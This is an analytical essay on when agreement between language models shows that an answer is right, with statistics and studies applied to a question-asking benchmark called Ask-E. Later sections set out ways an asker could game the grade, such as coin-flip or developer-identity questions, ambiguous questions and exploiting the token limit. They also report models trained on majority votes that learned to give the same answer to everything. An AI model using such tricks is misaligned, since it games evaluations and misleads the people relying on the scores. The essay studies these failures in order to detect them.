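Asking a model the same question again can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. A different model may not make that mistake, so a match between two models can be better evidence than two matching answers from one. Ask-E relies on this when it treats a boundary solver as successful because its answer matches the cross-check solver's. How good the evidence is depends on whether the question has one right answer, the solvers do better than chance, they don't share errors, and there are many wrong answers they could give.

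### The chance that an agreed answer is right

Suppose two solvers answer independently and are right with probabilities *a* and *b*. A solver that goes wrong picks one of *w* wrong answers at random. Both solvers are right with probability *ab*. Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and in one out of *w* of those cases they happen to pick the same wrong answer. Therefore

share of agreed answers that are right = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / w)

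If two solvers are each right 60% of the time, independently of each other, both are right on 36% of questions and both are wrong on 16%. When a question has only two options, two wrong solvers always agree, so the solvers agree on 52% of questions, and 69% (36/52) of their agreed answers are right. With 100 equally likely wrong answers, they agree on a wrong one only 0.16% of the time, and 99.6% of their agreed answers are right.

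| Possible wrong answers | Agreed answers that are right, each solver 60% accurate | Agreed answers that are right, each solver 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.2% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 87.1% | 15.8% |
| 9 | 95.3% | 36.0% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 86.2% |

The last column shows why solvers have to beat chance. With four options, a random guesser is right 25% of the time, so a solver with 20% accuracy does worse than guessing. When two such solvers agree, their answer is less likely to be right than one solver's answer alone. With 100 wrong answers, a guesser is right only about 1% of the time, so agreement between two solvers with 20% accuracy is strong evidence. In general, a second solver's agreement makes an answer more likely to be right only if that solver's accuracy is above 1/(w + 1), the accuracy of random guessing.

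The number of possible wrong answers matters only because it affects how often two solvers make the same mistake. Any integer could be a wrong answer to the question about squares on a 5-by-5 grid, but most solvers that get it wrong will probably say 30 or 40. If two solvers are each right 60% of the time, and they give the same answer in half the cases where both are wrong, only 82% of the answers they agree on are right, however many other wrong answers are possible.

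Solvers can also fail on the same questions without giving the same wrong answer, because some questions are hard. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu (2026) found an average correlation of 0.47 between the errors of models from different companies, where 0 means that the models fail independently and 1 that they always fail together. At that correlation, two solvers that are each right on 60% of the questions are both wrong on 27% instead of 16%, and both right on 47% instead of 36%. If their wrong answers still scatter over 100 values, 99.4% of their agreed answers are right, almost as many as before. If they give the same wrong answer on half of the questions they both miss, the figure falls to 78%. Failing on the same questions therefore does little to make agreement less reliable unless the models also give the same wrong answers.

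This reasoning applies only when the question has exactly one right answer. If it has none, agreement shows only that the models respond alike, and if it has several, two models can disagree and both be right.

### Test theory without an answer key

Researchers studied how to judge people from their agreement long before language models existed. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene considered doctors who assess the same patients and sometimes disagree, when nobody knows the patients' true condition. Their method starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each doctor's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. Work on language models still draws on this idea, and *Decomposing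 and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites it.

William Batchelder and Kimball Romney wrote *Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (1988) with anthropologists in mind. Anthropologists who study what the members of a group know often can't answer the questions they ask. The paper assumes that the same answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently of each other given that key, and that each person's competence is the same on every question. Under these assumptions, the agreement between people reveals how much each of them knows, and the answers of the most knowledgeable people can count for more in reconstructing the key.

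A simple case with two options shows how this works. Let a solver's edge be *d* = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is its accuracy. The edge is 1 for a solver that is always right, 0 for a guesser and −1 for a solver that is always wrong. If two independent solvers have the edges *d<sub>1</sub>* and *d<sub>2</sub>* and agree on a share *m* of the questions, then

2m − 1 = d<sub>1</sub>d<sub>2</sub>

Suppose three solvers answer many questions. Solvers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of them, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products of their edges are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve solver 1 and dividing by the third gives

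d<sub>1</sub>² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So solver 1 has an edge of 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for solver 2 and 70% for solver 3, all without knowing the correct answers.

But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Solvers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as these three. Asking more questions doesn't help, because both sets of accuracies produce the same agreement rates. Agreement can show how far each solver is from guessing, but we need some other reason to believe the solvers are usually right.

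With more than two options, the same problem arises whenever a group shares a mistake. If four models all say that the grid contains 30 squares, their answers look the same whether the right answer is 30 or 50. Checking the models on some questions with known answers would give us a reason to trust them, and Ning Liu also recommends this. A group of models can choose an answer without any labels, but we need a few hundred problems with known answers to predict how reliable the group's choices are in a new subject.

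### Ranking models without labels

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Poor-Supervised Evaluation for SuperLLM via Mutual Consistency*, apply this kind of reasoning to language models, for use on questions that people can't label accurately. They rank models by how often each one agrees with a reference model. They prove that this ranking matches the ranking by true accuracy if the reference model answers independently of the other models, it does better than random guessing, and there are infinitely many questions.

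The proof uses the same terms as the agreement formula. If a question has *T* possible answers, a model with accuracy *a* agrees with a reference model of accuracy *r* at the rate

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) / (T − 1)

An extra point of accuracy therefore changes the agreement rate by (Tr − 1) / (T − 1) points. With four options and a reference model that is right 70% of the time, a 10-point gap in accuracy produces a 6-point gap in agreement. If the reference model is right 25% of the time, the agreement gap disappears, and below that the better model agrees less often.

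The independence condition is strict, because it also rules out a reference model that tends to get the same questions wrong as the other models. Yuan and colleagues accept that real models don't meet it, and found that models from the same series, such as Llama 2, tend to favor each other. Their algorithm, PEEM, reduces the problem by using every model as a reference for the others. It starts with equal weights and scores each model by its weighted agreement with the rest. Then it gives more weight to models with high scores, drops the weakest reference model, and repeats the process until the average score stops rising.

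Yuan and colleagues tested PEEM on 16 models with competition problems whose answers they knew. On average over seven areas of mathematics, its scores correlated at 0.97 with true accuracy, compared with 0.87 for a plain average of each model's agreement with the others. These models were unusually easy to rank because their accuracy varied widely, from 0.9% to 40% on the precalculus problems. Models of similar ability would be a harder test.

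Their results also show how much the choice of a single reference model matters. On the precalculus problems, agreement with the strongest of the 16 models had a correlation of 0.97 with true accuracy, while agreement with the weakest had a correlation of −0.39, so better models tended to agree with the weakest model less. A weak cross-check solver could be just as misleading in Ask-E.

### When one model agrees with itself

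The theory describes ideal solvers, so we also need to know how often agreement goes with right answers in practice. The largest recent test, Ding's study of July 2026, looked at agreement among answers from a single model. The 53 course participants collected 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, sampling 50 at a time. The questions came from GPQA, which has four options per question, and AIME, where the answer can be any integer from 0 to 999. Ding then examined how the share of the 50 answers that agreed related to whether the most common answer was right.

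Higher agreement went with higher accuracy in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. For every model and prompt, the correlation was higher on AIME than on GPQA. We would expect this from the agreement formula because AIME has many more possible wrong answers, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

GPT-4.1, the most consistent model, had the weakest link between agreement and accuracy. On GPQA, an average of 89% of its answers to a question agreed, but its most common answer was right only 48% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4.1 mini's. Even when at least 80% of its answers agreed, the most common one was wrong in 48% of cases. When a model's answers nearly always agree, agreement gives little indication of which ones to doubt.

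There are now much stronger models than GPT-4.1, which Ding calls a frontier model. A small check on 48 GPQA questions suggests the pattern isn't limited to GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave consistent answers less often and was right slightly more often.

Some of the agreement on GPQA had little to do with the content of the answers. Ding put the options of 48 questions in different orders and asked GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini again. GPT-4.1 consistently chose the same content on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Both models avoided option D whatever it contained. A model can therefore repeat a letter partly because of the option's position.

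Newer models also repeat many of their mistakes when a question is altered. In October 2026, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four financial datasets (*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*). They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or adding irrelevant text, and wrote three variants for each kind of change. They made 23,170 comparisons between a model's answer to the original question and its answers to the variants, and the original answer was wrong in 2,014 of them. The model's answers were highly consistent (at least 0.8 out of 1) in 60% of those cases, and in 77.7% of the highly consistent cases it gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

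The 60% sounds worse than it is, because about 90% of all the comparisons were highly consistent. The counts can also show how often consistent answers were right:

| Consistency score | Comparisons | Original answer right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 20,792 | 94.2% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 66.3% |

Consistency was informative, since keeping only the consistent answers would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But most of the errors would remain, and asking the same model again would rarely expose them. Both results come from the same data, so anyone who reports that agreement predicts accuracy should also report how many wrong answers were also consistent.

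### When a different model agrees

Two other studies from 2026 bring in a second model and reach more favorable conclusions. In March, Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second model read the question and the answer. The second model didn't have to solve anything. The researchers looked at the probability *p<sub>t</sub>* that it gave to each token of the answer, and combined these into a measure of surprise. For an answer with *n* tokens,

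surprise = exp(−(1/n) Σ<sub>t</sub> log p<sub>t</sub>)

If the second model gives every token a probability of 50%, the surprise is 2. If it gives every token 10%, the surprise is 10, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

To judge this signal, Gorbett and Jana calculated the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer causes more surprise than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the average was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty about its own answer. The gain was smaller on school arithmetic. On trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty sometimes worked better.

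These were small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the second model was more accurate than the first in every pair for which Gorbett and Jana give detailed results. On MMLU, they found no sign that a larger accuracy gap improved the signal, which suggests that the second model helped by being different. They also note that the signal is better, but takes much more compute, when the second model works out its own answer, as Ask-E's cross-check solver does.

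Ning Liu's July 2026 study is closer to Ask-E. Four models from different companies (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved every problem once without seeing the others' work. Liu calls them a jury. The table shows how often the jury was right when all four agreed, and how often all four gave the same wrong answer.

| Benchmark | Unanimous answers that were right | Questions with a unanimous wrong answer |
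|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 100% | 0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, up to ten options) | 70.2% | 14.3% |

Liu concludes that shared errors are close to zero in competition mathematics. However, the four models agreed on a wrong answer to 4.0% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a harder set of mathematics and science problems that Liu uses for mathematics. Their most common answer was right on 73.4% of the problems, so they were unanimously right on at most 73.4%. At least 5% of their unanimous answers were therefore wrong.

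The GPQA figure is based on very few questions. Judging by the percentages, the jury was unanimous on 26 of the 198 questions and wrong on 6 of those. Liu examined all six. In two cases the jury was right and the grading program had failed to recognize the answer. In another, all four models gave an enthalpy of 1900 kJ per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. With the two grading errors corrected, 22 of the 26 unanimous answers were right, or 85%.

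There may be more grading errors among the other GPQA questions. The jury's most common answer matched the key on only 37% of them, while Ding found that one jury member, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on 63% of a sample of 48. The results on MATH-500 are more trustworthy because grading is easier and many more answers are unanimous.

One reason for the better results in these two studies is that different models repeat each other's mistakes less than one model repeats its own. Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between answers from the same model, 0.52 between models from one family, and 0.47 between models from different families. But when Liu compared juries of different models against repeated answers from one model at equal accuracy, the juries' advantage was 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and almost nothing on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

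The choice of questions matters at least as much. Liu's figure of 99.5% comes from problems where the jury's most common answer was right 95.6% of the time anyway. According to the answer keys, 23% of the unanimous answers on GPQA and 30% of those on MMLU-Pro were wrong, which is much closer to Ding's results.

The studies also measure different things. Gorbett and Jana's 0.73 is clearly better than 0.59, but in about a quarter of random comparisons the right answer still causes more surprise than the wrong one. Ding reports how often an answer with high agreement is wrong, and Zhang, Gondara and Novikova report how many errors show high agreement. A signal can beat the alternatives and still miss most of a model's errors.

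### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* contains the largest comparison of wrong answers. One of its datasets covers 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

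If two solvers are each right 60% of the time, and choose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, they would be right in 79% of the cases where they agree, instead of the 87% in the first table. Even unrelated solvers would choose the same wrong option more often than chance, because people who write multiple-choice tests try to make the wrong options tempting, and some are more tempting than others. So not all of this overlap is evidence that the models think alike, but it weakens agreement as evidence by the same amount whatever the cause.

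The paper also reports that when one model's answers are used to grade others, models less accurate than the grading model get scores that are too high, because they receive credit for mistakes they share with it. More accurate models get scores that are too low, because they lose credit when they answer correctly and the grading model doesn't. A cross-check solver would distort the scores of boundary solvers in the same way, which is one more reason to choose a cross-check solver that is clearly stronger than all of them.

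Models from different companies also share errors. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. That is 71%, compared with the 38% expected if the models had chosen independently, each with its own preferences among the wrong letters. The results were similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the overlap with Claude Opus 4.7 was smaller and could have been chance. All four models missed six of the questions, though some of those may have wrong answer keys.

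In Zhang, Gondara and Novikova's financial study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 items. The researchers say about 45 would be expected by chance, but this seems to be the figure for all shared errors, of which there were 282. If each model were consistently wrong on about 5% of items, they would both be consistently wrong on only about a dozen by chance. Either way, the overlap is much larger than independent errors would produce, although difficult questions would explain some of it.

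Models even agree about things that don't exist. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), one model wrote a multiple-choice question about an invented concept and marked one option as correct. Another model then answered the question with the options reordered. The models agreed surprisingly often, even though there was nothing to know about the concept. Their answers must have depended on shared habits or on hints in the wording, but someone who saw only the matching answers might easily have mistaken them for knowledge.

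Despite these shared errors, models still often disagree. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found that any two models with an accuracy above 60% on MMLU-Pro gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. Independent models would probably disagree more. With ten options per question, two independent models that are each right 70% of the time would disagree on about half of the questions. Real models seem to be partly independent, so a second model adds some evidence, but less than the simple formula implies.

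### The conditions in Ask-E

Ask-E's mathematics questions meet most of the conditions fairly well, but the same grading would be much less reliable elsewhere.

| Condition | Ask-E's mathematics questions | Multiple choice | Contested subjects | Questions at the cross-check solver's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | Usually holds | Usually holds | Fails | Usually holds |
| Solvers beat chance | Usually holds | Fails on hard questions | Has no clear meaning | May fail |
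| Errors not shared | Uncertain | Often fails | Has no clear meaning | Likely to fail |
| Many wrong answers | Usually holds | Fails | Varies | Usually holds |

Most mathematics questions with short answers have one right answer. The main risk is an unstated convention, such as whether zero counts as a natural number. If the cross-check solver always makes the same assumption, the consensus rule doesn't detect the ambiguity, and a boundary solver that makes a different but reasonable assumption is marked wrong.

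A solver can easily beat chance when the answer could be almost any number. In the May results, both boundary solvers matched the cross-check solver in at least 44% of every asker's sessions, which would be practically impossible by guessing. However, a solver that beats chance overall can still tend to give the same wrong answer to a particular question.

Pratt and colleagues require short answers, and a question with a short answer usually has many possible wrong ones. But the asker's instructions don't rule out questions with only a few possible answers, such as the remainder when a number is divided by 3. Excluding such questions would make a match better evidence that the answer is right.

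Whether the solvers share errors is the hardest condition to check. Liu's results suggest that shared errors are rare in mathematics, but they cover only cases where four large models all made the same mistake. Ask-E counts a match between two models, and two will make the same mistake more often than four. The released session records allow a partial check. In any "too hard" session where the boundary solvers agree with each other, either they share an error or the cross-check solver is wrong. Counting these sessions would show how often at least one of these happens, and mathematicians could check a sample to see which.

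Agreement is most likely to mislead at the limit of the cross-check solver's ability. In the two invented cases below, the solvers' chances of being right are independent, and their wrong answers match at the rate shown.

| | Well within its ability | At its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-check solver right | 95% | 50% |
| Stronger boundary solver right | 90% | 30% |
| Weaker boundary solver right | 20% | 5% |
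| Two wrong answers coincide | 10% | 30% |
| Calibrated sessions with a right cross-check answer | 99.4% | 46.0% |

In the easier case, nearly every split comes from a right answer. At the limit, more than half of the splits come from shared errors, even though the cross-check solver is far better than chance. If wrong answers coincided only 5% of the time there, 80% of the splits would come from a right answer. So for hard questions, it matters a great deal how often wrong answers coincide, and nobody has published that rate for Ask-E.

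Models would give the same wrong answer more often on multiple-choice questions, at every level of difficulty. There are only a few wrong options, some are more tempting than others, and models may also tend to pick options in certain positions. Removing the options would help, as long as the question still has a single short answer.

In contested subjects, the first condition is already a problem. Yang and Wang had eight models score children's essays from a trial of a reading program, using the same written criteria as the human graders. Every model's scores showed that the program had improved the children's writing, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human scores. That all eight estimates were lower doesn't prove the human graders wrong, since the models could all be undervaluing the same qualities in an essay.

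They also had models label reports from Russian state television. Some models' labels supported the original study's finding that officials were more likely to get credit for good economic news, while other models' labels suggested that officials were more likely to get blamed for bad news. If an Ask-E question called for this kind of judgment, one boundary solver could match the cross-check solver just by interpreting the report the same way, and the asker would get credit for finding a difference in ability.

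## Can a model score well without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure?

Ask-E gives an asker the same credit for a split between solvers whether the losing solver lacks the mathematics to answer the question or just has an odd habit. Pratt and colleagues name this as one of the two main limitations of their work. They call ways of exploiting this "degenerate strategies" and give the example of a question that tells the solvers to flip a coin.

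### Coin flips and other questions with two answers

Suppose every model answers "heads" or "tails" at random with equal probability. The consensus rule then rejects three quarters of the sessions, and the boundary solvers differ in half of the rest, so only 12.5% of sessions are calibrated. That is worse than any asker's real score, and that many bad cross-checks would be easy to spot.

But models don't necessarily answer like fair coins. If one boundary solver always answers "heads" and the other always answers "tails", the question splits them every time the cross-check solver is consistent. The asker could discover these patterns in the probing rounds. It wouldn't need to predict the cross-check solver's answer, because with only two possible answers, exactly one of two solvers that disagree must match it.

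A question that requires no mathematics could even split the solvers by developer: "If Google made you, answer 1. Otherwise, answer 2." Google made five of the 20 boundary solvers, three Gemini and two Gemma models. If all 20 answered correctly, the question would split 5 × 15 = 75 of the 190 pairs, for a score of 39.5%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro has scored higher. The real figure could be lower, because some small models may be wrong about who made them.

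The three-sample rule wouldn't stop a question like this one, because Gemini 3.1 Pro would presumably answer 1 every time. Regrading with Claude Opus 5 wouldn't expose the problem either. Claude would answer 2, so the other solver in each split pair would match its answer and the score would stay the same. The asker's instructions call for a math question, but the grading doesn't enforce this. The best safeguard is that Pratt and colleagues have released the sessions, and anyone who read a few of these questions would see the problem.

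### Faulty questions

Ambiguity is harder to spot. The question "In how many ways can six people sit around a table?" has the answer 120 if rotating everyone by one seat counts as the same arrangement, and 720 if the seats are numbered. If the cross-check solver and one boundary solver always make the first assumption and the other boundary solver makes the second, the session is calibrated even though both boundary solvers counted correctly. The instruction to redraft ambiguous questions helps only if the asker notices the unstated assumption.

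Some questions have no sensible answer, and models often answer them anyway. *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers* (Rahman, Ye and colleagues, 2024) collects 363 faulty problems. In one, 8 pounds of feathers and 2 ounces of gold cost $932 together, and so do 14 pounds of feathers and 3 ounces of gold. This is possible only if a pound of feathers costs minus $233. Asked for the price of 5 pounds of feathers and 5 ounces of gold, GPT-4 Turbo answered $5,825, which follows from the algebra. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered $1,160, and a Qwen model answered $3,883.33. The best of ten models pointed out the fault in 33% of the problems, but in 96% when the researchers told it that the problem was faulty.

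If the feathers question appeared in Ask-E, the cross-check solver and one boundary solver might both work through the algebra and get $5,825, while the other boundary solver made a mistake. The split would then still measure some skill at algebra. The round-table question is worse for the benchmark because neither solver has made a mistake.

Models also differ in how readily they notice a fault in a problem, and this has little to do with how well they solve ordinary problems. *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,129 faulty versions of existing problems. A model got full credit for explaining the fault and half credit for a partial explanation. Grok 3 with reasoning scored 89%, GPT-4o 61%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 27%, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B had solved 89% of the original problems.

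When a faulty question splits a pair of boundary solvers, the result depends on the cross-check solver. If it always answers "no solution", the boundary solver that notices the fault wins, which is fair. But that solver loses if the cross-check solver answers as if the question were sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer than the models in both studies and probably notices more faults, but nobody has tested this on Ask-E's questions.

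Small models often write faulty questions. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a training method in which one copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another copy learns to solve them. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to check 200 of these questions from each round of training. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

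R-Zero trains only on questions where the solver's answers are divided, and in the fifth round only 28% of those were valid. Selecting questions for disagreement therefore also selected faulty ones. Ask-E also rewards disagreement, but between two models, and it rejects questions that the cross-check solver answers inconsistently. Its best askers are also far stronger than the 4-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues studied. It is still worth checking whether calibrated sessions contain more faulty questions than sessions that were too easy.

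### Running out of tokens

An asker could also set a long but simple calculation. If one solver needs 4,000 tokens for it and the other needs 8,000, usually only the first will finish within the 6,000-token limit, even if both use a correct method.

Pratt and colleagues' argument for the token limit, that a solver that runs out probably couldn't answer the question anyway, is weaker when the question is faulty. In Ma and colleagues' example, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds of it on rent, donates three quarters of the rest and gives his daughter $700. One model subtracted and answered that Zaid had −$200 left. A reasoning model went back and forth for more than 14,000 tokens. In Ask-E, if the cross-check answer were also −$200, the second model would lose because it kept rechecking an impossible result. Reasoning models showed this pattern across the faulty problems, and two of them,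 small versions of DeepSeek-R1, are also boundary solvers in Ask-E.

The asker can find out which solver is prone to this. When a reply in a probing round contains neither a boxed answer nor a summary, the asker receives a notice that the model failed to give a structured answer. An asker could exploit the limit by looking for this notice and then asking for a longer calculation.

When Pratt and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B on competition problems, they allowed it 32,000 tokens per answer, more than five times the limit for boundary solvers. They could measure how much the shorter limit matters by giving the losing solvers in calibrated sessions 32,000 tokens and counting how many splits disappear.

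### Quirks of particular models

Finding a weakness in one solver is part of the asker's task. Ministral 3B's trouble with counting strings was a mathematical weakness, so the asker deserved the credit. The asker would deserve less credit if the solver had only misread an unusual symbol, but it would get the same score in both cases.

The number of pairs limits how much an asker can gain this way, so a quirk of one model can help in at most a tenth of the sessions. A quirk shared by a whole family could help in many more. Half of the solvers are based on Qwen models, and a question that only those ten got wrong would score 52.6%. An asker might also benefit from habits that the Gemini boundary solvers share with the cross-check solver, but there is little sign of this, since the scores hardly changed when Claude Opus 5 did the grading.

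Pratt and colleagues report seeing no degenerate behavior in practice and say the consensus rule rejected very few sessions. The low rejection rate is good evidence against coin flips, but most of the other tricks would pass that rule. It also isn't surprising that the askers behaved well, because their instructions ask for a sound question and nobody had trained them to raise their scores, which would be a harder test.

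### Using the grade as a reward

Pratt and colleagues did three training runs, or seeds, with Qwen3.5-4B. The runs differed in the order of the boundary pairs and in the random sampling. Each run had 200 steps of 256 sessions, for a total of 51,200 sessions. Each session had three practice questions instead of four.

Pratt and colleagues rewarded the asker with 1 for a calibrated question, 0.2 for one that was too easy and −0.2 for one that was too hard. They found that training worked better when questions that were too easy earned more than those that were too hard, possibly because unclear questions tend to be counted as "too hard". The asker also lost 0.05 for each reply without the required sections.

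To discourage repetition, a program compared each question with the five most similar among the last 5,000 and paid a bonus for being different. If *r* is the reward for the outcome and *s* is the average similarity to those five questions, then

bonus = max(0, r) × (1 − s)

A question that was too hard therefore earned no bonus, however original, and one that was too easy earned a fifth of the bonus a calibrated question would. Without this condition, the asker could have collected the bonus by writing original but nonsensical questions.

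Training left out the benchmark's main safeguard, since the asker cross-checked its own questions with a single answer. It gave that answer at temperature zero, so even a coin flip had a definite cross-check answer. If the boundary solvers then answered "heads" or "tails" at random, the expected reward would be

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5

Given Qwen3.5-4B's outcomes on the benchmark in May, its ordinary questions would have scored about 0.39. This estimate leaves out the bonus for variety, and the pairs in training were different, but coin flips could well have scored higher than ordinary questions.

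The calibration rate rose in all three runs, but it would rise whether the questions improved or the asker found a trick. The model's results on competition problems are more informative. Pratt and colleagues had the model answer each problem eight times before and after training. The results after training are averages over the three runs.

| Test | Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Solved at least once in eight, before | Solved at least once in eight, after |
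|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 90 | 68.06% | 67.36% | 87.78% | 90.00% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 54.17% | 57.22% | 83.33% | 83.33% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 30 | 45.00% | 45.97% | 70.00% | 72.22% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 43.91% | 44.90% | 70.25% | 71.25% |

Accuracy on AIME 2022–2024 fell by an average of only 5 right answers out of 720. Two runs lost 7 and 9 right answers, and the third gained one. Testing the same untrained model twice would probably produce a larger difference. The eight answers to a problem seem to vary enough that, at a rough estimate, the two scores would typically differ by 1.7 points on this test, 2.9 points on the tests with 30 problems and 0.8 points on IMO-AnswerBench. The fall is therefore no evidence of harm, but most of the gains are also small enough to be noise.

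Pratt and colleagues report an average gain of 1.1 points, which weights the four tests equally. Each AIME 2025 problem therefore counts over 13 times as much as one from IMO-AnswerBench. If every problem counts equally, the average gain is 0.8 points, and the three runs gained 1.1, 1.2 and 0.1 points. On IMO-AnswerBench, the third run produced one more right answer out of 3,200.

They argue that the gain is real because all three runs improved, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. All three were compared with the same test of the untrained model, so if that model scored slightly low by chance, every run would look like an improvement. The training probably helped slightly and clearly didn't ruin the model's mathematics, but a model could learn a trick for splitting solvers without getting worse at mathematics. To rule that out, someone could take questions from the last steps of training,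 regrade them with a stronger cross-check solver, and read a sample.

### Voted answers on harder questions

Other researchers have trained models on agreement for longer, and some of these models did learn to agree without being right. R-Zero is the closest to Ask-E because it also rewards a model for writing questions. The solver answers each question ten times. If *s* is the share of answers that match the most common one, the question writer's reward, before a penalty for repetition, is

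reward = 1 − 2|s − ½|

The reward is highest when half of the answers match. A fair coin flip would earn about 0.75 on average, so R-Zero is more vulnerable to this trick than the Ask-E benchmark. The solver then trains on the questions with between three and seven matching answers, treating the majority answer as correct.

Huang and colleagues checked the voted answers with a Gemini model. They also tried a version in which a single model wrote and solved the questions. Both versions started from Qwen3-4B-Base, and the test score is an average over seven mathematics benchmarks.

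| Round | Voted answers right, two models | Test score, two models | Voted answers right, one model | Test score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, the voted answers were right 79%, 69% and 63% of the time in the first three rounds. The two judges apply different standards, but accuracy fell steeply under both. One reason is that the questions got harder. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's. *VisPlay* (2025), which applies a similar method to questions about images, estimates that the accuracy of its voted answers fell from 72% to 61% as the questions got harder.

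The single model's votes were less accurate in every round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. This matters for Ask-E's training, where the same weights wrote the question and supplied the cross-check answer. The benchmark avoids this overlap for every asker except Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The solver with two models kept improving for three rounds while its training answers got worse, so wrong answers alone don't explain the later decline. A smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline when 70.6% of its voted answers were still right. Li and colleagues found that faulty questions are part of the explanation. They trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them faulty, and another on the same set with the faulty questions repaired. The model trained on the repaired set scored 49.9 on the mathematics benchmarks, and the other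 scored 46.5.

Li and colleagues also ran R-Zero for ten rounds. The solver's score fell from 46.2 before training to 34.6, and by then only 2% of the voted answers to valid questions were right. They prevented this drop by training the solver to reject faulty questions and by penalizing repeated types of question. After ten rounds with these changes, the score was 51.9, and 55% of the voted answers to valid questions were right. But the solver first had to learn from examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had labeled, so this method still relies on outside answers.

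Voted answers can become more accurate during training, as they did in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) over three rounds that started with easy problems and gradually moved to harder ones.

### Agreeing without being right

The clearest cases of gaming come from models trained on existing problems with only a majority vote as the reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) sampled 32 answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. On the largest set of problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

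If a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, its best possible strategy is to always give the same answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was asked how to prepare a sugar solution. It correctly calculated that this would take 68.4 grams of sucrose, but then gave its final answer as 0. It received the full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

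*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports similar sharp declines under majority voting, and more stable results with a method that also uses rephrased versions of each question. Rephrasing makes it harder for a model to benefit from its reaction to one wording, but a model that answers 0 to everything would still give consistent answers across rephrasings.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why voting helps even though many of the voted answers are wrong. Each training step combines many questions, and each question contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The rest comes from the other questions in the step. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their effects mostly cancel out.

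To test this, they reversed some of the correct labels. Reversing up to 30% at random left the overall direction of training intact, but reversing the same share by a single rule, which penalized the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it. Even so, the model they trained on votes performed worse than the one trained on true answers.

By the same reasoning, the most harmful errors in Ask-E's training would probably come from tricks that work on many pairs, such as asking for coin flips or exploiting the token limit, because these would push the asker in the same direction every time. An occasional false split caused by a shared mistake would probably do little harm.

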